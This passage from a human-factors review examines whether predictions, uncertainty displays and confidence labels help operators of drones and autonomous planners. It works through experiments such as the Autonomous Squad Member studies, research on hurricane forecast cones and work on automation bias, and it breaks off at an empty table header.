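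Warner (1969), in *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems*, describes a method that Ziebolz and Paynter proposed in 1953. A computer runs a model of the vehicle much faster than real time, starting from the vehicle's present state. It repeats the run continually, and the operator sees the result as a path or a few points. The model also needs an assumption about what will happen to the controls, and Warner names four kinds of prediction according to that assumption. The drone examples are new:

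| Kind of prediction | Assumption about the controls | What it could show for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| On-line | The operator leaves them as they are | Where the drone will be if the operator holds this turn |
| Off-line | They will change in some preset way | Where the drone will be if the operator centres the stick in five seconds |
| Exploratory | The operator tries an input on the model before sending it to the vehicle | Where a turn to the north would lead |
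| Supervisory | An automatic controller sets them, and the model includes that controller | Where the drone will steer itself |

The operator of an autonomous drone mostly needs supervisory prediction. If the drone is due to turn at a waypoint in ten seconds, a predicted path based only on its present speed and heading will continue straight past the waypoint. The prediction model therefore has to include the rules the drone uses to choose its actions. This is fairly easy when the flight plan is fixed and much harder when the drone may change its plan during the flight.

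### Choosing how far ahead to predict

The prediction has to reach far enough ahead for the operator to act on it. Suppose a drone operator needs 20 seconds to notice a problem and decide what to do, and the drone needs another 15 seconds to turn away. A predicted flight path that covers only 30 seconds will show a collision course five seconds too late.

A longer line gives more warning but magnifies every error in the model. If the software's acceleration figure is wrong by 0.1 metres per second squared, the predicted position is off by 45 metres after 30 seconds, 180 metres after one minute and 720 metres after two. A five-degree wobble in the drone's heading swings the end of a 600-metre line by about 50 metres, and the end of a five-minute line by more than 500. An operator who sees the far end jumping about may reasonably stop looking at the line.

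The simple formula gives absurd results over long periods. After ten minutes it would put the accelerating drone 102 kilometres away, flying at close to the speed of sound. A longer prediction needs a better model, for example one in which the drone stops accelerating at cruising speed.

How far ahead a display should predict also depends on the decision the operator is making. Warner includes a spacecraft display that showed the craft's current orientation and its predicted orientation in 10 and 20 seconds, a span that suits someone steering by hand. A drone operator checking whether there is enough fuel needs a prediction that extends to the end of the flight leg.

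### Fuel at the end of the leg

Suppose the drone has 40 units of fuel and burns 2 a minute. The next leg takes 15 minutes, and the drone must keep a reserve of 5. The prediction is

fuel at the end = 40 − (2 × 15) = 10

The drone should therefore finish with 5 units more than it needs. If the screen shows only the fuel level, the operator has to find the burn rate and the length of the leg, multiply them, subtract the result from 40 and compare the answer with the reserve.

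A bar can spare the operator this arithmetic. The bar is 40 units long. The 30 units the drone will burn are pale, and the remaining 10 are solid. A line across the bar marks the reserve at 5, so the operator only has to see that the solid part reaches past the line. If a headwind stretches the leg to 18 minutes, the solid part shrinks to 4 and no longer reaches the line. Chen and colleagues expected fuller displays to increase workload because people have more to read, but thought calculated predictions could offset some of the increase.

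The accuracy of the bar's prediction depends on the burn rate the software uses. Suppose the drone has 27 units left after five minutes, when it should have 30. If the software still uses the planned rate of 2 units a minute, it predicts 7 units at the end of the leg, which looks safe. If it uses the measured rate of 2.6 units a minute, it predicts 1. In either case, a small mark showing where the fuel level should be by now would reveal the discrepancy.

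A 2015 experiment by Wright and colleagues raises some doubt about whether such predictions lead to better decisions. As Bhaskara describes it, participants chose routes for a simulated team of soldiers moving between checkpoints. One display coloured each route by the energy or time it would take. Another added reasons, and a third added both reasons and a bar graph predicting how each choice would affect resource use over the whole mission. In the first version of the task, resource use didn't differ between displays. In the second, which added a robot to the team, people with the bar graph used more fuel than people with just colours and reasons, but less than people with colours alone, and battery use didn't differ.

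Bhaskara takes this as a sign that predictions may have hindered performance. Another explanation is that, because participants in the second version had to make sure the team arrived with enough fuel and battery power, those who could see that they had enough may have felt less need to save. The reserve line on the drone's bar could have the same effect, since an operator may treat every plan that ends above it as equally good. That is harmless unless the drone might need the spare fuel, for example for a second detour.

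### Predictions for people at the controls

Warner tested predictions in a task where people had to bring a simulated object to a target and stop it there as quickly as possible. The object moved without friction, like a spacecraft. The control could push it one way, push it the other way or leave it alone, so people had to judge when to reverse the push.

With exploratory prediction, people timed the reversal about equally well in all conditions. They did nearly as well with on-line prediction, unless they had to decide very quickly. Without a prediction, their performance varied more and generally got worse the further ahead they had to predict in their heads. Warner concluded that predictor displays may be useful when people have a lot of information to process and can't rely on a short mental prediction.

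Warner also wanted comparisons with displays that give the operator a command, such as "reverse now". This is a fair challenge, because a computer that can predict the effect of each action can often work out the best one. A prediction is more useful than a command when the operator knows something the model leaves out. For example, if the convoy has stopped to change a tyre, it may not matter if the drone returns late.

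In *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display*, Wickens and Morphew (1997) tested whether pilots benefit from a prediction of where another aircraft is going. Flight instructors flew a simple simulator towards a waypoint while a second aircraft approached, usually on a course that would bring it too close. The pilots had to keep the other aircraft out of a zone extending three miles to each side and 1,500 feet above and below. The report gives the number of pilots as 18 in its abstract and 15 in its method section.

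All three displays had a line showing where the pilot's own aircraft would be over the next 45 seconds, which was about four nautical miles at the prescribed speed of 325 knots. The plainest display had no such line for the other aircraft. Another display added one, and the fullest display also had a "threat vector", a line that started at the point on the pilot's own path where the two aircraft would be closest and pointed towards the other aircraft. Its length matched the size of the protected zone, so if it touched the other aircraft's predicted path, the pilot was heading for a breach of that zone.

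Adding the other aircraft's line and adding the threat vector both improved separation between the aircraft and reduced the workload that pilots reported. The benefit of the line is easier to isolate than usual, because two of the displays differed only in whether they included it. The threat vector gave pilots information they couldn't read directly from two crossing lines, since aircraft whose paths cross may reach the crossing point at different times. However, pilots who had the threat vector made more turns, which partly offset the reduction in workload.

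The pilots also had to watch for faint targets at the top of the screen, a task that stood in for looking out of the window. They did it equally well with all three displays, so the predictions took little time away from this task and freed none for it. The lower workload is encouraging, but Wickens and Morphew cite earlier work in which predictive displays improved tracking and could also increase workload. Nine out of ten encounters were conflicts, so pilots had good reason to study the lines. The experiment provides little evidence about whether they would notice a predicted conflict after hours of uneventful flying.

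### The Autonomous Squad Member

Warner's participants and the pilots controlled a vehicle themselves, whereas the US Army Research Laboratory studied predictions for people who watch a machine that makes its own choices. The machine, the Autonomous Squad Member, is a simulated ground robot that travels with a squad of soldiers on foot.

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students equally among three displays. The students watched an icon of the robot move along a set path and answered questions as it moved. The first display used coloured icons to show the condition of four resources, such as the battery and communications. The second also marked areas of the map that would help or endanger the robot, for example because of rough ground or enemy shelling. The third added a second set of icons for the expected condition of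 each resource at the end of the route, and used opacity to show which map areas were uncertain.

Boyce and colleagues compared all three groups on the four questions below, which students could answer with any of the displays. The percentages are average scores.

| Question | Status only | Status and map areas | Status, map areas, predictions and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
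| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource needs the least concern? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
| When did the robot's status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |

Across these questions, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. A joint test of the four scores was statistically significant, but none of the follow-up comparisons between displays was. Boyce and colleagues say the results partly support their expectation that each addition would increase awareness, although these averages did not rise with the additions. A separate comparison of the two fuller displays, using six questions, also found no difference.

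The predictions seemed to have no effect, probably because none of the experiment's eight questions asked directly about the future. The students could see the battery's predicted condition at the end of the route, but they had to report what was happening now or had already happened. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the predictions helped with projection. With only 15 students per display, it could also have missed a moderate effect on the answers to the eight questions.

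Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, had 60 people monitor the robot while looking for threats in a virtual environment. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the 2018 review by Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, describes the displays and results in more detail. Each person used four displays, in an order that varied between people. The plainest display showed details such as the robot's location, resources and goal. The second added the main reason for the robot's actions, and the third added predictions, such as its resource use and arrival time. The fourth also showed uncertainty, but this did not improve awareness further.

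This time the questions covered all three levels of situation awareness:

- People's basic perception of the robot didn't differ significantly between the displays.
- As mentioned earlier, they understood the robot's reasons better when the display also showed its predictions.
- They were also better at predicting its future state with the predictions than with either of the plainer displays.

The effects were modest. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues give effect sizes (eta squared) of 0.061 and 0.066, so the choice of display accounted for roughly 6% or 7% of the variation in scores. Workload didn't differ between the displays.

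The result for perception makes sense because every display contained the basic facts. It is also mildly reassuring, since the extra icons could have distracted people from those facts. The improvement in projection is less impressive because people may simply have remembered the prediction icons.

The improvement in comprehension is more interesting, because a predicted outcome doesn't directly state a reason. Seeing the outcome may make the reason easier to understand, since "save time" means more to an operator who can also see that the robot is predicted to arrive early and use much of its battery. As in other experiments with cumulative displays, though, nobody saw predictions without reasons.

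Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, tested four displays for the robot and also found that people were most aware when the display included predictions along with the robot's plans and reasons. The results, as Bhaskara reports them, match the 2017 findings at all three levels of awareness. The match is so close that the two papers may share data, so it is safer not to count them as independent confirmation. In both, people only monitored the robot and did not decide what it should do.

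### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested decisions directly in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software planner offered a recommended plan and an alternative, and the student chose one. Each student completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the planner's recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's wishes.

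The simplest display showed only the basic plan. The next added the planner's reasons, using text and a wheel whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display showed both predictions and uncertainty. It marked the planner's uncertainty by making the relevant wedge or vehicle icon see-through and by adding statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

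Bhaskara reports the rates of correct acceptance and rejection for the two fuller displays and their gains over the plainest one. The first two rows below come from these figures, and the other rows follow from the rates in those two rows and the planner's error rate. The sensitivity and bias values are approximate because they come from group averages.

| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons, prediction and uncertainty |
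|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (hit rate) | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong advice refused (correct rejection rate) | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Right decisions overall | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.34 | −0.17 |

Accepting every recommendation would have made people right 62.5% of the time, and with the plainest display they did only a little better than that. When the display also gave reasons, people accepted more of the right advice and refused more of the wrong advice. The fullest display made almost no further difference to acceptance, but people refused significantly more of the wrong advice and had a weaker bias towards agreeing than with the other displays. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

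This is a better result than in the experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, where fuller displays mainly helped people accept correct advice. One reason may be that the planner made mistakes because it lacked information the participants had. Reading that the planner was unsure about the fog could have reminded them of a message about the weather. The planner was also wrong more often than in Tatasciore and colleagues' task, which gave people more reason to check it.

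The experiment is much weaker evidence for showing predictions themselves. A warning that fog may affect speed is quite different from a forecast that a boat will arrive in twelve minutes. Bhaskara attributes the extra rejections to the uncertainty information, which seems the more natural reading, but the fullest display added predictions and uncertainty information together. A follow-up experiment added them in separate steps.

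### Learning to predict or reading the answer

A displayed prediction might teach operators how the system behaves and make them better at predicting it themselves, but it might also let them manage without learning. The experiments suggest that people do leave some of the predicting to the display, but provide little evidence on what people learn.

Warner's results suggest that exploratory prediction replaced people's own mental prediction. Without a displayed prediction, people generally did worse the further ahead they had to think. With exploratory prediction, their timing stayed about equally accurate. If they had still been relying on mental prediction, their accuracy should have fallen in the harder conditions. Presumably they watched the predicted path and acted when it reached the target.

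Warner lists shorter learning times among the benefits that earlier studies found. But people can learn to do a task quickly with a predictor without learning to make the predictions themselves. Someone who has learned to keep the end of the predictor's line on a target may have little idea how the vehicle would respond if the line disappeared.

The best hint that showing predictions teaches operators something is that people understood the Autonomous Squad Member's reasons better when they also saw its predictions. This suggests that they connected the predictions to the reasons instead of just reading the predictions. It doesn't show that they could have made the predictions themselves, or that their understanding would have lasted once the icons were gone.

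A direct test would compare operators who had used predictions for several weeks and then had them removed with operators who had never had them. There doesn't seem to be a published test of this kind for these displays. The Squad Member experiment could offer a first clue, because the order of displays varied. If operators learn from predictions, those who had already used them should do better with the plainer displays than those who had not.

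Whether replacement is a problem depends on how often the prediction fails. For example, the bar might predict that a tank of 40 units will have 25 left after 15 minutes of use at 2 units a minute. An operator who can roughly estimate that this would use 30 units will notice that something is wrong, but one who has only ever looked at the reserve line may see a comfortable margin. During training, the software could ask operators to mark where they expect the bar to end before it shows the prediction. This would give them practice at estimating and show their instructor whether they can do it, but it would take too long during an urgent decision.

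## Showing how uncertain a prediction is

The fuel forecast for the convoy's drone was a single figure of 10 units at the end of a 15-minute leg, with a reserve of 5. That figure could be wrong because the gauge misread the 40 units in the tank or because the software has the wrong burn rate for the drone's load. The wind may also change, which would make the forecast wrong even if the gauge and burn rate were right. An operator can check the gauge against the fuel the drone took on, and the burn rate against the last few minutes of flight. They can guard against a change in wind only by keeping a safety margin or getting a newer weather report.

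Suppose a headwind may raise the burn from 2 units a minute to as much as 2.5. At the higher rate,

fuel at the end = 40 − (2.5 × 15) = 2.5

The forecast now runs from 2.5 to 10, with the reserve inside that range. The drone will use some of its reserve if it burns more than about 2.33 units a minute. If every rate between 2 and 2.5 is equally likely, the chance of that is one in three. A bar that ends at 10 does not show this risk, and neither does one that ends at 6.25, the middle of the range, because both end above the reserve line.

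### How error grows

An error in the gauge reading stays the same size however far ahead the display predicts, but an error in a rate grows. If the software has the drone's speed wrong by 1 metre a second, the predicted position is off by 60 metres after a minute and 600 metres after ten. Random errors grow more slowly because they partly cancel out. If gusts randomly push the drone about 60 metres ahead of or behind schedule each minute, the typical error grows with the square root of time, reaching about 180 metres after nine minutes, compared with 540 metres for the constant error in speed.

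According to PreventionWeb, US hurricane maps showed a storm's predicted path as a line until 2002, when the "cone of uncertainty" replaced it. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, the cone encloses a series of circles along the predicted path, each just large enough to hold two-thirds of the agency's forecast errors over the previous five years. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the circles have a radius of 25 nautical miles at 12 hours ahead, 95 at three days and 200 at five days.

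Because the circles come from past averages, the cone is equally wide for a storm that is easy to predict and one that is hard to predict. A band around the drone's route would have the same weakness if the software based its width on all earlier flights. The band would be too wide on a calm day and too narrow near a storm, when the operator most needs it to be accurate.

### Six ways to show the same forecast

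A designer could show the one-in-three risk to the fuel reserve in at least six ways:

| Format | What the operator would see | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "33% chance of using reserve fuel" | How much of the reserve the drone might use |
| Verbal label | "May use reserve fuel" | How likely "may" is |
| Colour code | An amber fuel bar | What makes it amber |
| Band | A pale stretch from 2.5 to 10, crossing the reserve line | Which values in the band are more likely |
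| Sample outcomes | Twelve thin marks, each from one simulated flight | Outcomes between and beyond the marks |
| Dot plot | Twelve dots along the fuel scale, four of them below the reserve line | Outcomes rarer than about one in twelve |

Sample outcomes and dot plots look similar, but the software draws sample outcomes at random, so two or six of the twelve marks could easily fall below the line. In a dot plot, the software places the dots so that each represents an equal share of the probability.

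People's reactions to a probability depend on how the designer writes it. Chen and colleagues note that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 seems slight, while a rise in the odds from 19:1 to 99:1 seems fivefold, although the two are the same change. People also tend to take risks when a choice is about losses and avoid them when it is about gains. An operator who reads "33% chance of using reserve fuel" may therefore be more willing to continue than one who reads "67% chance of keeping the reserve". For military work, Chen and colleagues recommend showing the chance of success, and they add that graphics did not remove this bias.

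They also found the research on formats inconsistent. In one study of bets on basketball games, people sometimes made better choices with verbal cues than with probabilities. Some researchers found that people reason better with frequencies, such as "four flights in twelve", but others found that frequencies did not remove people's errors. A dot plot shows frequencies graphically, so this disagreement applies to dot plots too.

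Two of the more successful formats that Chen and colleagues describe showed which part of a forecast was uncertain. In an air traffic control study, colours and symbols marked the likely error in an aircraft's speed and heading. This worked better than showing the automation's overall probability estimate, even when the logic behind the estimate was also shown. In a planning task, green, yellow and red showed the reliability of information such as travel time and exposure to weather. When the task became more demanding, performance fell less among people who had these colours.

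One symbol can show only so much detail. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that used panels, colours and positions to show five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. They expected it to be hard to learn, and two quite different situations could produce almost identical icons.

### The cone that looks like a growing storm

On a map, people can mistake a band of uncertainty for a physical object. In *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017) showed 179 students either a hurricane cone or a set of possible storm tracks made from the same forecast. The students had to assume that the storm would hit an oil rig and estimate the storm's size or wind speed when it arrived. Neither display contained information about how the storm's size or wind speed would change.

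Afterwards, 70% of the students who had seen the cone agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of those who had seen the tracks. The cone group also gave higher estimates of the hurricane's size (by 0.69 of a step on a nine-step scale) and wind speed (by 0.85 of a step) at the centre of the forecast. Only 39% of the cone group recognised that the forecasters were less certain about the path further ahead, which is what the widening cone means. In the tracks group, still only 53% did.

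Separate tracks often led students to a different mistake, which was to expect more damage at a place because a track crossed it. In a second experiment, 43 students saw pairs of oil rigs about 100 kilometres apart and chose the one that would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig closer to the centre of the forecast. Students wrongly chose the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials when it lay on a track, compared with 12 of 688 when the closer rig lay on one. In a third experiment, students could also answer "equal damage", but those who picked a rig still chose the farther one more than half the time when it lay on a track.

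These students treated a few sample tracks as the actual routes the storm might take. A drone operator could make the same mistake with a set of possible flight paths, worrying about a single line that clips closed airspace or assuming a gap between two lines is safe. Drawing more lines would fill the gaps, but Padilla and colleagues warn that crowded lines are hard to tell apart.

People can also mistake the edge of a band for a firm limit. Skeptical Science describes a survey of over 2,800 people in Florida by Scotney Evans, a researcher at the University of Miami, and colleagues. Nearly half assumed that a storm's forecast cone contained all its possible tracks, but a third of past forecast errors fell outside the circles used to draw the cone. Respondents with more education were sometimes more likely to misread parts of the cone.

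A new design may reduce the harm from this mistake. The National Hurricane Center's *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* describes a cone on trial in 2026 that should contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. The cone uses ellipses to separate errors in the storm's predicted speed from errors in its predicted direction. This would also help the convoy's operator, because a speed error affects when the drone gets back to the road and a direction error affects whether it strays into closed airspace. But a cone that covers more of the possible tracks is generally wider, and some people may think the extra width means a bigger storm.

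Most of this evidence comes from members of the public, and only 3% of the students in the first experiment had been through a hurricane. An operator can learn during training what a band means, but Padilla and colleagues cite studies in which even trained experts misread ordinary error bars, so training may not be enough.

A similar problem may have affected the Autonomous Squad Member, the simulated robot whose operators gained no further benefit when its display added uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, when a hazard's position was uncertain, the display surrounded the hazard's icon with a larger, fainter area. An operator could easily read this as a larger hazard, but the experiment didn't test for that mistake.

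### Adding uncertainty to a recommended plan

Mercado and colleagues added predictions and uncertainty to a planner's display at the same time, so their experiment couldn't show which of the two helped students refuse wrong advice. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a follow-up in which participants again defended a base with a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. According to the 2018 review *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, one display showed the plan and the reasons for it, the next added predictions, and the fullest also added uncertainty.

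The predictions included which vehicle would arrive first. The display showed uncertainty by stating what information the planner lacked and what it assumed instead. Bhaskara quotes an example in which the display reads "It is uncertain how long the search will take" and adds that the planner assumes a quick search. A participant who has read a report that the missing man is hiding can see at once that this assumption is doubtful.

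Participants made the best decisions with the fullest display, and their reported workload didn't increase significantly. They took longer to decide with the fuller displays, probably because there was more to read. The 2018 review also mentions an experiment in which people identified targets more accurately when an automated classifier's display included sensor accuracy and uncertainty, but they took longer and their workload increased.

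The accounts of the follow-up disagree about its displays. In 2020, Stowers and colleagues described the plainest display as just a map with proposed routes, and listed reasons and uncertainty as the additions, without mentioning a separate step for predictions. If the last step added both predictions and uncertainty, the follow-up would have the same weakness as the original experiment. But Bhaskara describes separate statements for predictions and uncertainty, which supports the version in the 2018 review.

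Earlier conference reports describe less favourable reactions from participants. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016) reports that usability seemed to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, even though performance improved. Bhaskara adds that usability scores were highest with predictions and lowest once uncertainty was included, but that the report gave no statistics for this. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) mentions possible harm to usability and trust.

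The 2018 review reports that trust in the planner's analysis increased with the fuller displays. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies of interfaces based on the SAT model, found that transparency raised trust but that adding uncertainty raised it no further. These results are compatible, because trust could rise over the whole series of displays and still level off or dip at the last step. Lower usability is a more practical worry, because operators may switch off a display they dislike even if they make better decisions with it.

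### Confidence labels that changed decisions but not accuracy

A planner can also give its overall confidence in a recommendation without explaining what is in doubt. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested this at the University of Western Australia with 131 students. They chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Every student used both a less detailed and a more detailed display of the planner's reasoning, and 67 of them also saw whether the planner was "highly" or "somewhat" confident.

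Among students who saw no confidence labels, the fuller display raised the hit rate from 85% to 91% and sensitivity from 1.79 to 2.18, but barely changed the correct rejection rate (72% and 73%). Across all students, it also led to faster decisions, lower workload and higher ratings for trust and usability.

The confidence labels made no overall difference to any of these measures. The students did pay attention to them, though:

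| | No labels | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 88% | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice refused | 73% | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.99 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.31 | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.3 s | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |

When the planner's confidence was high, students accepted more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. When its confidence was only moderate, they were more cautious but no better at telling good advice from bad. The fuller display of the planner's reasoning didn't change this pattern. The drop to 64% is less precise than the other figures because each student saw only ten missions in which the planner's confidence was high and its advice was wrong.

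Inaccurate labels can't explain the result, because advice labelled highly confident was right exactly 90% of the time and advice labelled somewhat confident exactly 60%, and the students learned these figures in training. But even accurate labels may not help much in deciding whether to accept advice. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, someone who can't check the advice should accept it whenever it is more likely right than wrong, which was true under both labels.

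The students could check the advice, so in principle the labels could still have helped them decide how strictly to judge it. Under signal detection theory, if p is the chance that the advice is right, ln is the natural logarithm and both mistakes are equally bad, the best cut-off is

best c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

For a sensitivity of 2, this gives cut-offs of −0.20 for somewhat confident advice and −1.10 for highly confident advice. Someone without labels should use −0.55 throughout. Even students who used the labels perfectly would have made only about 89 right decisions in every 100, compared with about 87 without labels.

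### When confidence information helps

Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received automated advice about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw a graph of the system's current confidence followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. The system's advice was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low.

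Some of the pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, 75% of which was wrong. The same rule would have failed in the 2024 study, where accepting only the high-confidence advice would have produced 65 right decisions in every 100, compared with 75 for accepting all the advice.

The harm each mistake would do also affects whether a label is useful. If accepting a bad route for the drone is three times as harmful as refusing a good one, an operator who can't check the route should accept it only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The operator should therefore accept a route labeled 90% and refuse one labeled 60%. In the students' task, both mistakes simply counted as wrong answers.

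Other work suggests that confidence information is more useful to busy people. Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies in which people performed better with a graded alarm ("ok", "potentially too high", "too high") than with one that had two settings. Those participants had another task, so the middle setting could help them decide when to interrupt it to check. By contrast, two studies by Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from graded confidence when people judged whether a picture contained more blue or orange dots. It made no difference whether the confidence appeared as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39:1.

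The students in the 2024 study had up to 25 seconds per mission and no other task except rating their workload afterwards. They had already chosen the right vehicle more than 80% of the time in practice missions without advice. An operator with twelve drones may have time to check only two or three plans properly, and could use confidence labels to choose which ones. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest testing the labels while people also do other tasks.

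Confidence information is most dangerous when the planner lacks an important fact. A planner that has no report of a second storm may assign high confidence to a route that runs through it. If the operator reacts as the students did, the high-confidence label will make them less likely to refuse that route. A statement such as "assumes no other storms within 50 kilometres" would let the operator check the assumption against the latest weather report.

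## What extra information costs in workload, time and judgement

A fuller display gives the operator more to read, but it can also spare them mental work. Van de Merwe and colleagues looked for both effects in the 17 experiments they reviewed in 2022. They compared the results in words because some experimenters had published too few statistics for them to calculate an average effect.

Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness. Five found that a fuller display improved it on at least one measure, and the other four found no effect. None found that a fuller display made it worse.

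Only two experiments found that a fuller display increased workload, and neither result is clear-cut. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the display, which may only mean that they were reading. In the other, people gave higher ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about six kinds of demand, but the increase came mainly from the rating for physical demand. The experimenters attributed this to people having more text to read. The other experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction.

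The results also varied with the operator's role:

| Operator's role | Workload with a fuller display | Situation awareness | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging proposals | No change | Measured once, with mixed results | Better decisions in three experiments, no change in one; decision times rose in one, fell in two and stayed the same in one |
| Supervising and stepping in | Often lower, but higher in one experiment | Better or unchanged | Mostly better, but not when automation ran whole nuclear plant procedures |
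| Only watching | No consistent effect | Some improvement | Hardly measured |

The benefits are clearest for people who have something to decide, which makes sense because they can use a reason or a prediction straight away. But there are only five or six experiments for each role, and the experiments differ in many other ways.

### Two later attempts at an average

Later researchers tried to calculate an average effect and reached different conclusions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, who found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed. Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

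Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, was much less positive. She found 46 eligible experiments, compared with the 81 studies she counts in the other meta-analysis, and concluded that there was little evidence for transparency as a general principle. She also grouped comparisons by how many kinds of information the fuller display added, to avoid averaging very different changes. One of her analyses covers ten studies, and she writes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that it doesn't support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average.

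Ten studies with varied results could easily miss a real benefit, so that result doesn't show that transparency has no effect. When she presented the work, Rajabiyazdi had not yet analysed the results for workload or checked whether unpublished failures might be distorting the average. Sargent and colleagues had more studies, but these covered information as different as raw sensor data, confidence ratings and instructions about an algorithm. A large average benefit across all of these is weak evidence that one more panel on the drone's screen will help.

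### Choosing between two vehicles

Researchers at the University of Western Australia used much the same task in a series of experiments. A student chooses which of two unmanned vehicles to send to a search area. Each vehicle has a score for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores are better. The weights of the three scores change from mission to mission. With weights of 80%, 10% and 10%, the student only has to compare the vehicles on one score, but with 40%, 40% and 20% they have to compare two.

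Symbols on the map, such as rain, change a vehicle's score if they lie on its route. A planner called the Recommender uses all this to propose one of the vehicles. In the two experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues published in 2025, its proposal was correct 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the Recommender had left out a symbol, miscalculated the effect of one, or both.

An invented mission shows what the student has to catch. Travel time has a weight of 80%, and the Recommender has overlooked the rain.

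| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time without delays | 20 | 24 |
| Delay from rain on the route | 7 | 0 |
| Correct travel time | 27 | 24 |
| Travel time the Recommender calculates | 20 | 24 |

The Recommender proposes vehicle 1, although vehicle 2 is faster. A student with the plainer display has to add the 7 to the 20 to find this out. The fuller display has a bar for each vehicle's travel time, with a symbol above it for each factor the Recommender took into account. A student who compares the bars with the map will see that the rain symbol is missing. But the fuller display also labels vehicle 1 as better on travel time and outlines its bar in green, so a student who only glances at it sees two more signs in favour of the wrong vehicle.

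Students also couldn't reject the advice every time they found an error, because on a tenth of the missions where the Recommender proposed the right vehicle, it had made a mistake too small to matter.

### Six experiments pooled

Tatasciore and colleagues combined the results of six experiments with this kind of task, giving more weight to the more precise ones. With the fuller display, students accepted more of the correct advice and made correct decisions faster. They also rated workload lower and trust and usability higher. Their sensitivity improved, but their agreement bias was stronger. They rejected wrong advice about as often as with the plainer display.

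These results make it unlikely that the fuller display was a burden in this task. They include two experiments in which the main test found no significant improvement in sensitivity, so the researchers didn't pool only their successes. However, all six experiments came from the same research group and used similar displays. Pooling them gives a more precise answer for this task, but doesn't show that it applies to other tasks.

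A rise in hits alone can produce a stronger agreement bias, so the stronger bias doesn't mean that students accepted more wrong advice. But correct rejections should have risen too. In the experiment on confidence labels by Tatasciore and colleagues, for example, students without labels would have reached about 89% for hits and 77% for correct rejections if their sensitivity had improved as much without any change in bias. They actually reached 91% and 73%, so nearly all of the improvement in their judgement was in accepting good advice rather than catching bad advice.

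### Why people agree more

One possible explanation is that people check less when the display seems to have done the checking for them. Mosier and Skitka named this "automation bias" in 1996, describing it as using a decision aid "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In one of the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, pilots did less to verify a planner's proposals when given more information about those proposals. The faster decisions in the vehicle task also fit this explanation, but a good graph can speed up careful checking too.

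Alternatively, the extra trust may be justified. If advice is right 80% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an operator with a sensitivity of 2 should lean strongly towards accepting it, with a bias (c) of about −0.69. In the first of the 2025 experiments, c moved from −0.30 with the plainer display to −0.48 with the fuller one. By that standard, students were too reluctant to accept advice with either display, and the fuller one brought them closer to the ideal. But if accepting wrong advice is three times as harmful as refusing correct advice, the best value of c is about −0.14, and the fuller display moved students further from it.

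People whose trust is justified should become more careful when mistakes have worse consequences, but the evidence on whether they do is mixed. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar task, in which students checked more and rejected more wrong advice when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. The same kind of penalty made no difference in Tatasciore and colleagues' own first experiment.

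The detail itself may also persuade people. Three graphs with numbers and green outlines look like the result of careful work, even when the Recommender has left out the rain. Students could then study the display closely and still accept the wrong vehicle, because they would treat the graphs as evidence for the advice when the graphs only show the calculation behind it.

Experiments could distinguish between these explanations. The table shows what researchers would expect to find if each explanation were the only true one, although all three may well be partly true.

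| Experiment | Less checking | Justified trust | Persuasion by detail |
|---|---|---|---|
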